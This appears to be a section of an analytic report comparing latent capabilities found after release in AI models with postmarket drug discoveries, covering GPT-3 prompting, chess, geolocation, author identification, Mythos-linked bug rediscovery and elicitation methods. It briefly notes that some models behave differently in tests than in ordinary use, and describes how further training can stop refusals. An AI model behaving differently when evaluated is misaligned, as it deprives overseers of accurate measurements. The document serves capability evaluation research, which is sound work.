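*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence, had a safety action (69.2 percent), the first after a median of 2.2 years. These results look much worse than those of Downing and colleagues, but they include additions to the ordinary warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Of the 52 drugs, 33 had such an addition. Six had a new boxed warning, four a safety announcement and two a safety-related withdrawal, so at most 12 drugs,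 or 23 percent, had any of these three actions. The choice of what to count can thus change both the share of drugs affected and the apparent speed of discovery.

The length of follow-up matters just as much. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. That study estimated a 20 percent chance that a drug would acquire a boxed warning or leave the market over 25 years. Researchers who follow drugs for only about 12 years will miss any harm that takes 20 years to recognise, so their median time to recognition will be shorter.

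However long the follow-up, a study can count only the effects that someone has recognised. Suppose a group of drugs has 100 hidden harms, and doctors recognise 30 of them within ten years, at a median of four years. A study would report a median lag of four years, but the other 70 harms are still hidden, so the median for all 100 must be more than ten years, and may be much more. The same is true of beneficial uses. A survey of aspirin's uses in 1940 would not have listed heart attacks, although the drug had been on sale for 41 years.

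## AI capabilities that users found after release

Researchers have followed hundreds of drugs for a decade or more to see what people discovered about them. Nobody has done this for AI models, so the evidence on how long their capabilities go unrecognised comes from individual cases. Six of these cases have reasonably well-established dates. In some, the company that developed the model already knew more than the public did.

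### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened it to invited users in June. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. OpenAI had tested GPT-3's arithmetic by showing it a few solved problems and asking for the answer to a new one. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but multiplied them correctly only 29 percent of the time.

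In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon and other early users of GPT-3 found that the model could solve arithmetic problems it got wrong when asked directly if they set up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem aloud, according to *NN Inner Monologue* by the essayist Gwern. AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. The game's "Dragon" version used GPT-3. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists some of the original evidence, including posts of 17 July by a user called kleptid and threads on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where players had put problems to a character called Holo the Wise Wolf.

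The first observation therefore came about five weeks after the first outsiders got access. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and Gwern notes that several groups later rediscovered it, starting with the volunteer researchers of EleutherAI. The best-known paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), appeared in January 2022, about 18 months after the players' discovery. It gave the method the name most researchers now use and measured its effect on several models.

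The players had reported their discovery right away, but on game forums that few academics read. They wanted a better game and had no reason to run a controlled test. They were like the doctors who told nearby colleagues about a new use for a drug but never wrote it up.

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the one by Wei and colleagues, and takes the gap as a sign that developers may not be able to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. The case supports this worry, since OpenAI had tested arithmetic and still missed what the model could do. But 19 months is too long as a measure of the time during which nobody knew. The date of recognition is also arguable, because a paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had described the trick by February 2021, seven months after the players found it.

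The 2022 results also can't show how well the original 2020 model would have done, because Wei and colleagues tested later versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had apparently trained further to follow instructions. The players' transcripts are better evidence that the ability was there from the start, but people mostly post their successes, so the transcripts don't show how often the trick worked.

### Why working aloud helps

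A problem with several steps is easy to get wrong because one mistake usually spoils everything after it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the problem has n steps, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = p^n$$

Gwern uses the example of a five-step problem to explain why changing the prompt can matter so much. A model that is 90 percent accurate on each step reaches the right answer only 59 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent accurate on each step does so 95 percent of the time. A modest improvement on each step therefore makes the final answer much more accurate. Getting the same gain from a bigger model might take more than ten times the scale.

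Writing the steps down makes each one easier. To multiply 36 by 47, a person might work out 36 × 40 = 1,440 and 36 × 7 = 252, then add them to get 1,692. GPT-3 had no scratch memory for these intermediate results, so to answer immediately it had to do the whole calculation at once. If it wrote them down first, it could read them back. It seldom did this unprompted, probably because it had learned to imitate ordinary writing, in which people rarely show their working.

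Wei and colleagues tested the method by giving models eight worked examples before each new problem. PaLM, then Google's largest model, solved 18 percent of a set of school-level word problems when the examples gave only answers and 57 percent when they also showed the reasoning. On problems with a single step, the method helped very little or slightly reduced accuracy. The formula predicts this, since with n = 1 there are no later steps for an error to affect.

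The researchers also tested two other explanations. They had the model write a row of dots before its answer, in case the extra text helped only by giving it more computing time. They also had it give its reasoning after the answer, in case talking about the problem helped it recall relevant facts. Neither version did much better than asking directly, so the benefit seems to have come from writing out the steps before answering.

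The researchers then read 50 of the wrong solutions from another Google model. In 46 percent of these, the reasoning was almost right apart from a minor fault, such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step. The formula is still a simplification because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one.

The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. At 60 percent accuracy per step, a model would complete five steps correctly only 8 percent of the time. Someone who had tried the method on a small model in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that it was useless and would have had little reason to try it again on GPT-3.

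### Web pages and word meanings

Dario Amodei, who was a head of research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic, is often quoted as saying that a company must release a model to a million people to learn what it can do. He made the remark at a conference on 14 February 2023. The Washington Post reported it three days later in *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), which The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reprinted as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

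Amodei said that OpenAI noticed unexpected abilities while training GPT-3, including speaking Italian and writing programs in Python. The company learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said you have to "deploy it to a million people" before you discover some of a model's abilities. He worried that a company could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

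The tweet was probably by Sharif Shameem, a software developer. In mid-July 2020 he showed GPT-3 turning plain descriptions into working parts of web pages. Gwern's *GPT-3* gives one of his requests, which was for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number between 1 and 10. The code often worked or needed only small repairs.

OpenAI did not expect GPT-3 to be good at programming. In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, Amodei says that the Python results surprised him because the conventional wisdom was that such models couldn't reason at all. Python made up perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the text collected from the web, and nobody had worked on it, which convinced him that OpenAI could make the ability much stronger. But this surprise came before release, as Gwern notes that OpenAI already advertised code completion on its launch page. Shameem therefore extended a known ability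 to a kind of code that the company hadn't tried. Whether that counts as a new capability depends on whether one treats writing different kinds of code as separate abilities.

Shameem also made this discovery when far fewer than Amodei's million people had access, about a month after an invitation-only release. Suppose one user in 10,000 would think of trying a particular task. A company with 100 testers would have about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. With 10,000 users the chance would be 63 percent, and a million users would almost certainly include one. But early users of GPT-3 were much more likely than the public to be programmers, so a small group of them could find what a large random group might miss.

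Another GPT-3 case is less famous but in some ways more worrying, because OpenAI had tested for the right ability and got a misleading result. The test was Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 scored slightly below chance. Before the end of 2020, according to Gwern's directory, a user called Brockman had reached 69 percent on a practice set by changing the prompt. That was far above chance, though still well short of the 85 percent that the best specialised systems achieved.

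Reynolds and McDonell found a similar problem with translation. OpenAI had shown GPT-3 ten examples of French sentences with their English versions before asking for a new translation. The model did better with no examples, just the labels "French" and "English". Gwern suggests that the model had treated the ten examples as a story to continue. His general rule is that sampling a model's output "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

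### Chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to follow single instructions rather than hold a conversation. Within about a day, Grant Slatton, a software engineer, reported that it played chess at a rating of around 1,800, the level of a strong club player. He had earlier found that OpenAI's chat models could not play properly.

Slatton gave the model a game record in the notation that chess websites use and let it predict the next move. A chat model receives the same moves as part of a conversation, which looks much less like the game records in its training data. Mathieu Acher, a French computer scientist, then had the model play many games against chess programs. By the end of the month he had estimated its rating at about 1,750, though it attempted an illegal move in 16 percent of games. The model also coped with bizarre openings, so it can't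 have been relying only on memorised games.

OpenAI had not advertised the model as a chess player but may well have expected it to play. In a research paper that December, the company said that the training data for GPT-4, a larger model, included chess games, but only those by players rated 1,800 or higher. That statement does not cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and OpenAI has not said whether it measured that model's play before release.

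### Finding where a photograph was taken

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The model could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning about it. By the next day, people were posting photos of menus, street scenes and holidays on social media and asking o3 where they were taken. It was right often enough to alarm people concerned about privacy.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described watching o3 work out where a photo was taken as "surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining". He realised that ChatGPT had access to his approximate location, which made its success with a photo taken near his home less impressive, so he also tried photos from far away. Sam Patterson, an expert player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess the location of street photographs, lost to o3 over five rounds. o3 won even though he had added false coordinates to the image files, which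 shows that it was not relying on location data in the files. Five rounds are too few to rank it against human experts.

The ability was new to most users but not to OpenAI. In 2023 the company published the results of safety tests on a version of GPT-4 that could read images. It had tested geolocation specifically, noted the privacy risk, and reported that the model's answers were usually no more precise than the right city. OpenAI therefore knew to look for this kind of ability in o3, though it may not have known how precise o3 would be.

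The time from release to discovery also depends on which model's release is counted. TechCrunch reporters gave the same pictures to o3 and to GPT-4o, which had been available since May 2024, and found that GPT-4o usually gave the same correct answer. The public noticed the capability within a day of o3's release, but 11 months after GPT-4o's, although hobbyists had tried earlier models on similar puzzles. People probably paid attention to o3 partly because it displayed its reasoning, which made for entertaining screenshots.

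### Identifying an author from a short text

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, runs a set of private tests on new AI models. In one, she pastes in something she has written but never published and asks who wrote it. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), she announced on 17 April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, was the first model to pass.

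In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) reports that Claude named her from 125 words of a draft column about a Ukrainian television series. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT identified her from two of the five samples, and Google's Gemini apparently from none. Piper had turned off the memory feature, and she got the same result from a friend's computer and through the API, so Claude was probably not using her account details.

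Others quickly repeated the experiment. The next day, Stevens reported in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that Claude also recognised him, although he calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. When he asked Claude in a separate chat what it knew about him, it said it knew nothing, so asking a model about its abilities is evidently a poor way to discover them. By the end of the month, the columnist Megan McArdle had tried it too. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes her as saying that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the book in training.

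All these people have published a good deal under their own names, and Piper found that Claude could not identify friends of hers who hadn't. Mills objects in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Piper is an unusually easy target because she is the best-known writer in a style that many people in her circle share. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for any passage in that style would do very well on her tests, since she wrote all the passages.

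Some of Piper's own results support this objection. When she gave Claude a friend's messages from a private chat group, it suggested Piper herself and another member of the group. To measure Claude's accuracy, someone would have to mix her unpublished work with similar writing by other people and count how often Claude wrongly named her. But the objection does not explain how Claude recognised Stevens, or a fantasy novel that reads nothing like a political column.

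A reader of Piper's article suggested that Claude had learned from its training data that she liked to play this guessing game. This seems less likely, because she kept the test secret until a model passed it.

Opus 4.7 may have been the first Claude model with the full ability, since the previous version, Opus 4.6, had attributed the film review to someone else a week earlier. But enthusiasts had been sharing stories about language models recognising authors since at least 2024, and ChatGPT's two correct answers suggest that some of the ability existed outside Claude. Piper does not say whether Anthropic had tested for it. An ability like this can arise without anyone intending it, because a model can predict the next word of an essay more easily if it has inferred who probably wrote it.

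### Who found the capabilities, and how quickly

The table gives the earliest observation that anyone has documented. Somebody may have noticed sooner and said nothing.

| Capability and model | Release | First documented observation | Wider recognition | First finder | What the maker had tested or knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step arithmetic, GPT-3 | June 2020 | July 2020 | February 2021 to January 2022 | Hobbyists | Had tested arithmetic by direct questions only |
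| Web-page code, GPT-3 | June 2020 | July 2020 | July 2020 | Software developer | Knew it could write other code |
| Comparing word meanings, GPT-3 | June 2020 | By December 2020 | Mostly among specialists | Early user | Had tested it and found no ability |
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | Within about a day | September 2023 | Hobbyist | Probably suspected it; testing unknown |
| Photo geolocation, o3 | April 2025 | Within about a day | April 2025 | Hobbyists | Had tested an earlier model |
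| Author identification, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | Late April 2026 | Domain expert | Unknown |

Only the arithmetic and word-meaning cases are clearly latent capabilities that the maker had missed. In both, OpenAI had tested for the ability with a prompt that failed to bring it out. The ability to write web-page code was partly known, and the chess and geolocation abilities were probably known but not advertised. Author identification could have been either missed or unadvertised, depending on what Anthropic knew.

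Hobbyists made the first observation in half of the cases. Slatton counts as a hobbyist because he works as an engineer but explored the chess playing for fun. Piper counts as a domain expert because nobody is better placed to judge whether a passage is hers, and because she had unpublished writing to test with. Academic and company researchers found none of these capabilities first, but they helped confirm many of them. Acher measured the chess playing, and Wei and colleagues showed that step-by-step reasoning worked on thousands of problems. The cases leave out the makers' own discoveries, such as GPT-3's ability to write Python, because those came before release.

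These proportions are weak evidence about discoveries in general, because the sample includes only cases that users found and other people then talked about. The abilities were also easy to check, since users can tell whether a sum is right or a chess move is legal, and the person who took a photograph knows where they took it. If a model had an ability that only a virologist could recognise, far fewer people could notice it, and there would be no reason to expect a widely shared post within a day.

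The finders were also happy to tell everyone, whereas someone who discovered that a model was good at fraud might keep quiet.

### What a cohort of models would need

These six AI cases were chosen because users had discovered a capability, so nobody can calculate a median discovery lag from them. That would require a cohort, which starts with a group of products and follows all of them, including those in which nobody finds anything. DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel did this with the new drugs of 1998.

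An equivalent study of AI would cover every general-purpose model that a fixed list of companies released in, say, 2024, counting each updated version separately. The researchers would need to know what each company had established about each model by release day. Published safety documents provide only part of this information because companies leave out many tests. It would be better if each company deposited a dated list of the abilities it had tested for, with the results and prompts, that an outsider could open later.

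The researchers would also need a rule for what counts as one capability. AI has no equivalent of medicine's standard disease classifications, which let two people counting new uses of thalidomide reach roughly similar totals. Writing web pages could be a separate capability or part of programming, and a study that divided abilities more finely would count more discoveries and probably find different lags.

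Counting the capabilities that nobody has noticed is the hardest part. Researchers could keep old models and test them again later, such as by checking which 2024 models already had abilities that people had discovered by 2026, using only methods that were realistic in 2024. If a model had an ability that nobody had ever reported in it, they would record that the ability was still unrecognised after two years. They would have to choose their test material carefully. For example, Piper has now published the passages she used, so they are no longer a fair test of newer models.

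Such a study could then use the standard method for incomplete follow-up, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The estimated share of capabilities still unrecognised at time t is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \leq t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where d is the number of capabilities that people recognise at each time tᵢ and n is the number that were still unrecognised and under observation just before. Suppose a study starts with eight latent capabilities. Users recognise one in the first month, the company withdraws a model with another in the second, and users recognise one more in the third. The estimate is (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/6), or about 73 percent still unrecognised after three months. Someone who looked only at the two discoveries would report an average lag of two months.

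Withdrawals like the one in this example are common. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer check how well those models did arithmetic in July 2020. Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone can keep a copy, but a cohort of only those would leave out most of the models people use. To include hosted models, companies would have to keep each old version running, or at least store it, and let researchers use it after public access ends.

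## Deliberate searches for capabilities in released AI models

Developers and outside evaluators can also search for capabilities on purpose, much as laboratories screen drugs. Unlike a typical drug screen, which tests thousands of drugs against one disease, an evaluation usually tests one model on many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model might be good at so many things that testing them all is nearly impossible. Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into each task.

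### How evaluators elicit a capability

The easiest method is to change the prompt. An evaluator can ask for step-by-step reasoning, show the model solved examples, or format the request like text in which the task normally appears, as Slatton did with chess. Another model can write hundreds of alternative prompts, and the evaluator keeps whichever works best.

Tools and scaffolding help with longer tasks. A model looking for flaws in a program will usually do better if it can run the program and see whether it crashes. Scaffolding can divide the work into parts, keep notes and have several copies of the model criticise one another's ideas. More computing time lets the model reason longer before it answers.

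An evaluator can also let the model try many times. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of seeing a rare side effect grows with the size of a drug trial. If a model has a 2 percent chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 87 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake. Repetition helps only if someone can pick out the successes. An evaluator can easily check whether an attack program works by running it on a test machine, but has no quick way to tell which of 100 proposed economic policies is best.

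Finally, the evaluator can train the model a little more, by giving it examples of the task or rewarding good answers. This can make the model succeed often at a task it rarely managed before, and also stop it from refusing.

### Why a poor score is only a lower bound

As with GPT-3 and word meanings, a model that fails a test may still have the capability. If an evaluator makes 300 attempts with one prompt and all of them fail, the true success rate with that prompt could still be as high as 1 percent, by the rule of three. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 300 failures are also weak evidence about what would happen with a different prompt or better tools.

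The tools available during a test can change the score considerably. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two results for OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model solved 20 percent of the problems when it had eight tries at each, and 32 percent when it could use the programming language Python, a tool that any programmer could have given it. Newer models score far higher than either result.

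An evaluator's own software can make a model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test of GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The research group's scaffolding kept timing out, so its staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31 percent, when the previous record was 19 percent. Counting the timeouts as wrong answers would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability. Tests may also underestimate a model because some models behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

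### How much elicitation adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure these gains. Because different methods improve different skills, the researchers used computing power as a common unit. They took a model trained with an amount of computing C, noted its score with the added method, and estimated the amount C′ needed to train a model that would get the same score without the method. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

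Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other simple tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing, so the gain from tool use on these tests was equivalent to increasing training computing at least 20-fold.

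| Kind of method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and others (Toolformer) | More than 20 on several benchmarks | About 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | Agent with memory that learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
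| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Same |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and the further training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. People who cannot afford to build a leading model could therefore improve one substantially. The researchers suggested that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protections before a model's test results reach a dangerous level, since someone will probably find a way to make the model more capable.

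The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had to compare results from papers with different models and methods. The gains depend heavily on the task. Training a model on examples of people following instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on tests of following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to predict such gains, concluded that the existing data were insufficient. It called for experiments on how well methods combine, and on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, because an average over ordinary tasks may not predict those capabilities well.

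Developers' work gives some idea of what further training can add. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the second version of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, averaged 48 on its developers' tests, up from 35, although they had left most of the original training unchanged. The article compares this to a Formula 1 team that makes its car much faster over the year by improving everything except the chassis and engine.

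### Rediscovering software flaws with older and smaller models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could begin securing important software before similar models became widely available. But if released models could already find the same flaws, attackers had access to the capability before anyone recognised it.

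Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested this by isolating the code that contained the flaws and giving it to small, cheap open-weight models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the models recovered much of the same analysis. All eight models detected a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, according to *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*. One of the eight used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words).

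Results for the OpenBSD flaw were much less consistent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the full published attack in a single run and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, described the OpenBSD code as robust. In a separate test by the company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in three out of three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. An evaluator who tested only one or two of these models could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about what released models could do.

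Fort's test was much easier than the original search, because finding the right few lines among millions is a large part of the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* stresses that he had not shown that a cheap model would find the same flaws if asked to search a large codebase for security problems. It adds that AISLE's researchers accepted that building working attacks might require a model like Mythos. Detecting a flaw in code known to contain one is also weak evidence unless the model can recognise safe code, since a model that called all code dangerous would get a perfect score.

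*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used a harder test, based on six flaws linked to Mythos. The researchers gave each model the source file containing the flaw, but did not tell it what the flaw was or where in the file to look. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, a flaw in the video software FFmpeg in two of three, and another FFmpeg flaw once. Claude Opus 4.7 found only the FreeBSD flaw, and only once. Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, suggested many flaws but none of the six. Someone would have had to check all of its suggestions, as with false hits in a drug screen.

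AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with the model that used 3.6 billion parameters, and that it found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers part of the objection to Fort's first test. But AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that the software around a model matters more than the model, and it built its scanner after Anthropic had shown what could be found.

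*Code-Augur* (2026) provides similar evidence from outside AISLE. It presents an agent that infers the rules a program is supposed to follow and looks for places where the program breaks them. Running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had been the first to report. Finding it took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. One success on a known flaw doesn't show how often the agent would succeed elsewhere.

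These tests suggest that parts of the capability were available well before Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b about eight months earlier, in August 2025, and the model could apparently analyse the OpenBSD flaw if someone gave it the right code. There is much less evidence that it could have found the flaw unaided. How long the discovery lag was therefore depends on whether the capability means explaining a flaw, finding it in a given file, or searching a whole operating system and building an attack.

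### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu call everything a model can already produce within a finite budget its "accessible support". Elicitation makes behaviour within that support more reliable, while creation extends the support. When a model succeeds at a task only after further training, its developer had missed the capability if the training elicited it, but not if the training created it. The type of training does not determine which occurred, since imitating examples can teach a model something new, and rewarding good answers can merely make it repeat its occasional successes.

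The mathematics of reward-based training shows why elicitation can look like creation. Such training often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Under the best solution to this trade-off, the odds of a right answer over a wrong one become

$$\frac{q(\text{right})}{q(\text{wrong})} = \frac{p_0(\text{right})}{p_0(\text{wrong})} \times \exp\left(\frac{R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{\beta}\right)$$

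where p₀ is the probability before training, q is the probability afterwards, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. If the difference in reward divided by β is 5, the trained model will be right about 13 percent of the time. If it is 10, the model will be right about 96 percent of the time. The improvement is dramatic, but the original model could already produce the answer. If the original probability were zero, no reward could raise it.

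To tell whether further training revealed a capability or added it, an evaluator can go back to the original model and try many more times. If a model can write a certain kind of attack program after further training, and the original model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the capability was already there. An evaluator who tried ten times would probably have missed it, while 3,000 attempts would have had about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If the original model never succeeds in any realistic number of attempts, and the new training data contained techniques new to the model, the further training probably added the capability.

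Tasks with many difficult steps are harder to classify. A model may be able to do each step but almost never complete all of them in one attempt, so it succeeds only when software saves promising partial solutions and builds on them. Li and Liu place these cases near the boundary but closer to creation, because the software changes what the model can reach. But under the release-day condition, the capability was latent if people could realistically have built that software when the model came out.

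Li and Liu offer an argument without experiments and do not say how large the budget should be. A government agency can pay for many more attempts than a hobbyist can, so the two could classify the same result differently. Evaluators could help resolve such disagreements by publishing how many attempts they made and what they spent.

### How results depend on the person asking

A model's answers also depend on what the person questioning it already knows. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) examines this. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had co-written a forthcoming report on a new kind of biological threat. Before it was published, he could test whether AI models were able to work out the danger without access to a description of it.

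He recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who did not know the report's findings, and gave them an hour to predict the consequences of the scenario. Ten used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two used web search alone. Those with Claude averaged about 28 out of 100 and those without it about 43, but the difference is not meaningful with so few people. An old magazine article on a related subject scored 36 by the same standard.

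Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks, and its summary of the conversation scored 80. The other participants had mostly accepted the model's mistaken first answers, but Esvelt asked it for examples and further implications, and asked it to reconsider its answers whether or not they were right. He tried the same approach with Haiku 3.5, a smaller Claude model, which scored 5 and did not correct its mistake even after repeated questioning.

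Esvelt suggests that models may go through stages. A model might at first be unable to reason about a threat, then reason about it only with an expert who already knows the answer, then with an expert who does not, and eventually with anyone. If so, an informed expert could give developers some warning before a model became useful to people without that knowledge. But he acknowledges that a later model might skip a stage, and that his questions may have given away more than he intended.

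The study is small and covers one threat. Copies of Sonnet 3.5 also graded all the answers, including the one Sonnet wrote, and may have favoured its style. But the difference between 28 and 80 is large enough to matter for any safety test. A developer that relied on capable biologists who had never thought of this threat would probably have concluded that Sonnet could not reason about it.

### A search through 4,000 mathematics problems

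The largest published search of 2026 was in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the papers cover about 9 percent of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

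Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole search cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved. At least one of the most important results, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

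A correct proof needs no further trial, unlike a drug that kills cells in a dish. Some 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof that the computer program Lean had checked. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for advanced mathematics. Because the search covered 4,000 problems, its success rate can be calculated, which isn't possible for the collection of discoveries by users. But that rate is only a lower bound on capability, because most of the roughly 3,600 problems that weren't solved probably got one prompt and a few hours.

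Since the model was unreleased, its mathematical ability does not count as a capability discovered after release. Researchers would have to give the same problems to older models to learn whether the public already had access to some of this ability. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot repeat most of the search exactly.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

Claude Mythos Preview provides a clearer example of a capability found after release, although only a limited group had access to the model. Anthropic already knew that Mythos could find programming mistakes in encryption software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers later found it could also discover mathematical weaknesses in the encryption methods themselves.

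One of these methods was HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US government was considering as a standard because it was meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

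Several copies of Mythos worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work, so a single attempt could easily have missed the attack. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Esvelt's biologists needed to know what to look for, but Mythos could explore for days and test its ideas by running them.

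Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, at most 12 weeks after it announced the model. Tools of this kind already existed in April, so the capability was probably latent from the start.

Anthropic's team used the same model to look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Researchers study such versions to learn how secure the full cipher is. In the first runs, Claude failed to find a better attack and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so do not try. Claude then rewrote its own scaffolding to search for new ideas.

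The researcher next chose a version of the cipher with seven of the full ten rounds of scrambling, and sent only three substantive prompts over the following three days, including one that read "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Mythos found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one, though still far too slow to use. Willison (2026) observes that the main human contribution was to encourage the model not to give up. The new scaffolding and extra computing time must also have helped; the model produced about a billion tokens in all. Anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have concluded that Mythos could not do this kind of research.

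Mythos developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, partly because they were not cryptographers and the attack was too impractical for anyone to run from start to finish. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

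## How far the comparison between drugs and AI models holds

OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic and missed what players of a text adventure found within weeks. Drug companies have overlooked uses of their own products in much the same way. This likeness is a reason to consult the history of drugs, but anyone who uses it to predict what will happen with AI has to assume several things:

1. Testing before release cannot cover everything people will do with a product.
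2. A large and varied group of users finds things the maker missed.
3. People who find something tell others.
4. The product stays the same long enough for knowledge about it to build up.
5. Once people recognise a danger, there is time to respond.
6. The recorded discoveries are a fair sample of what there was to discover.

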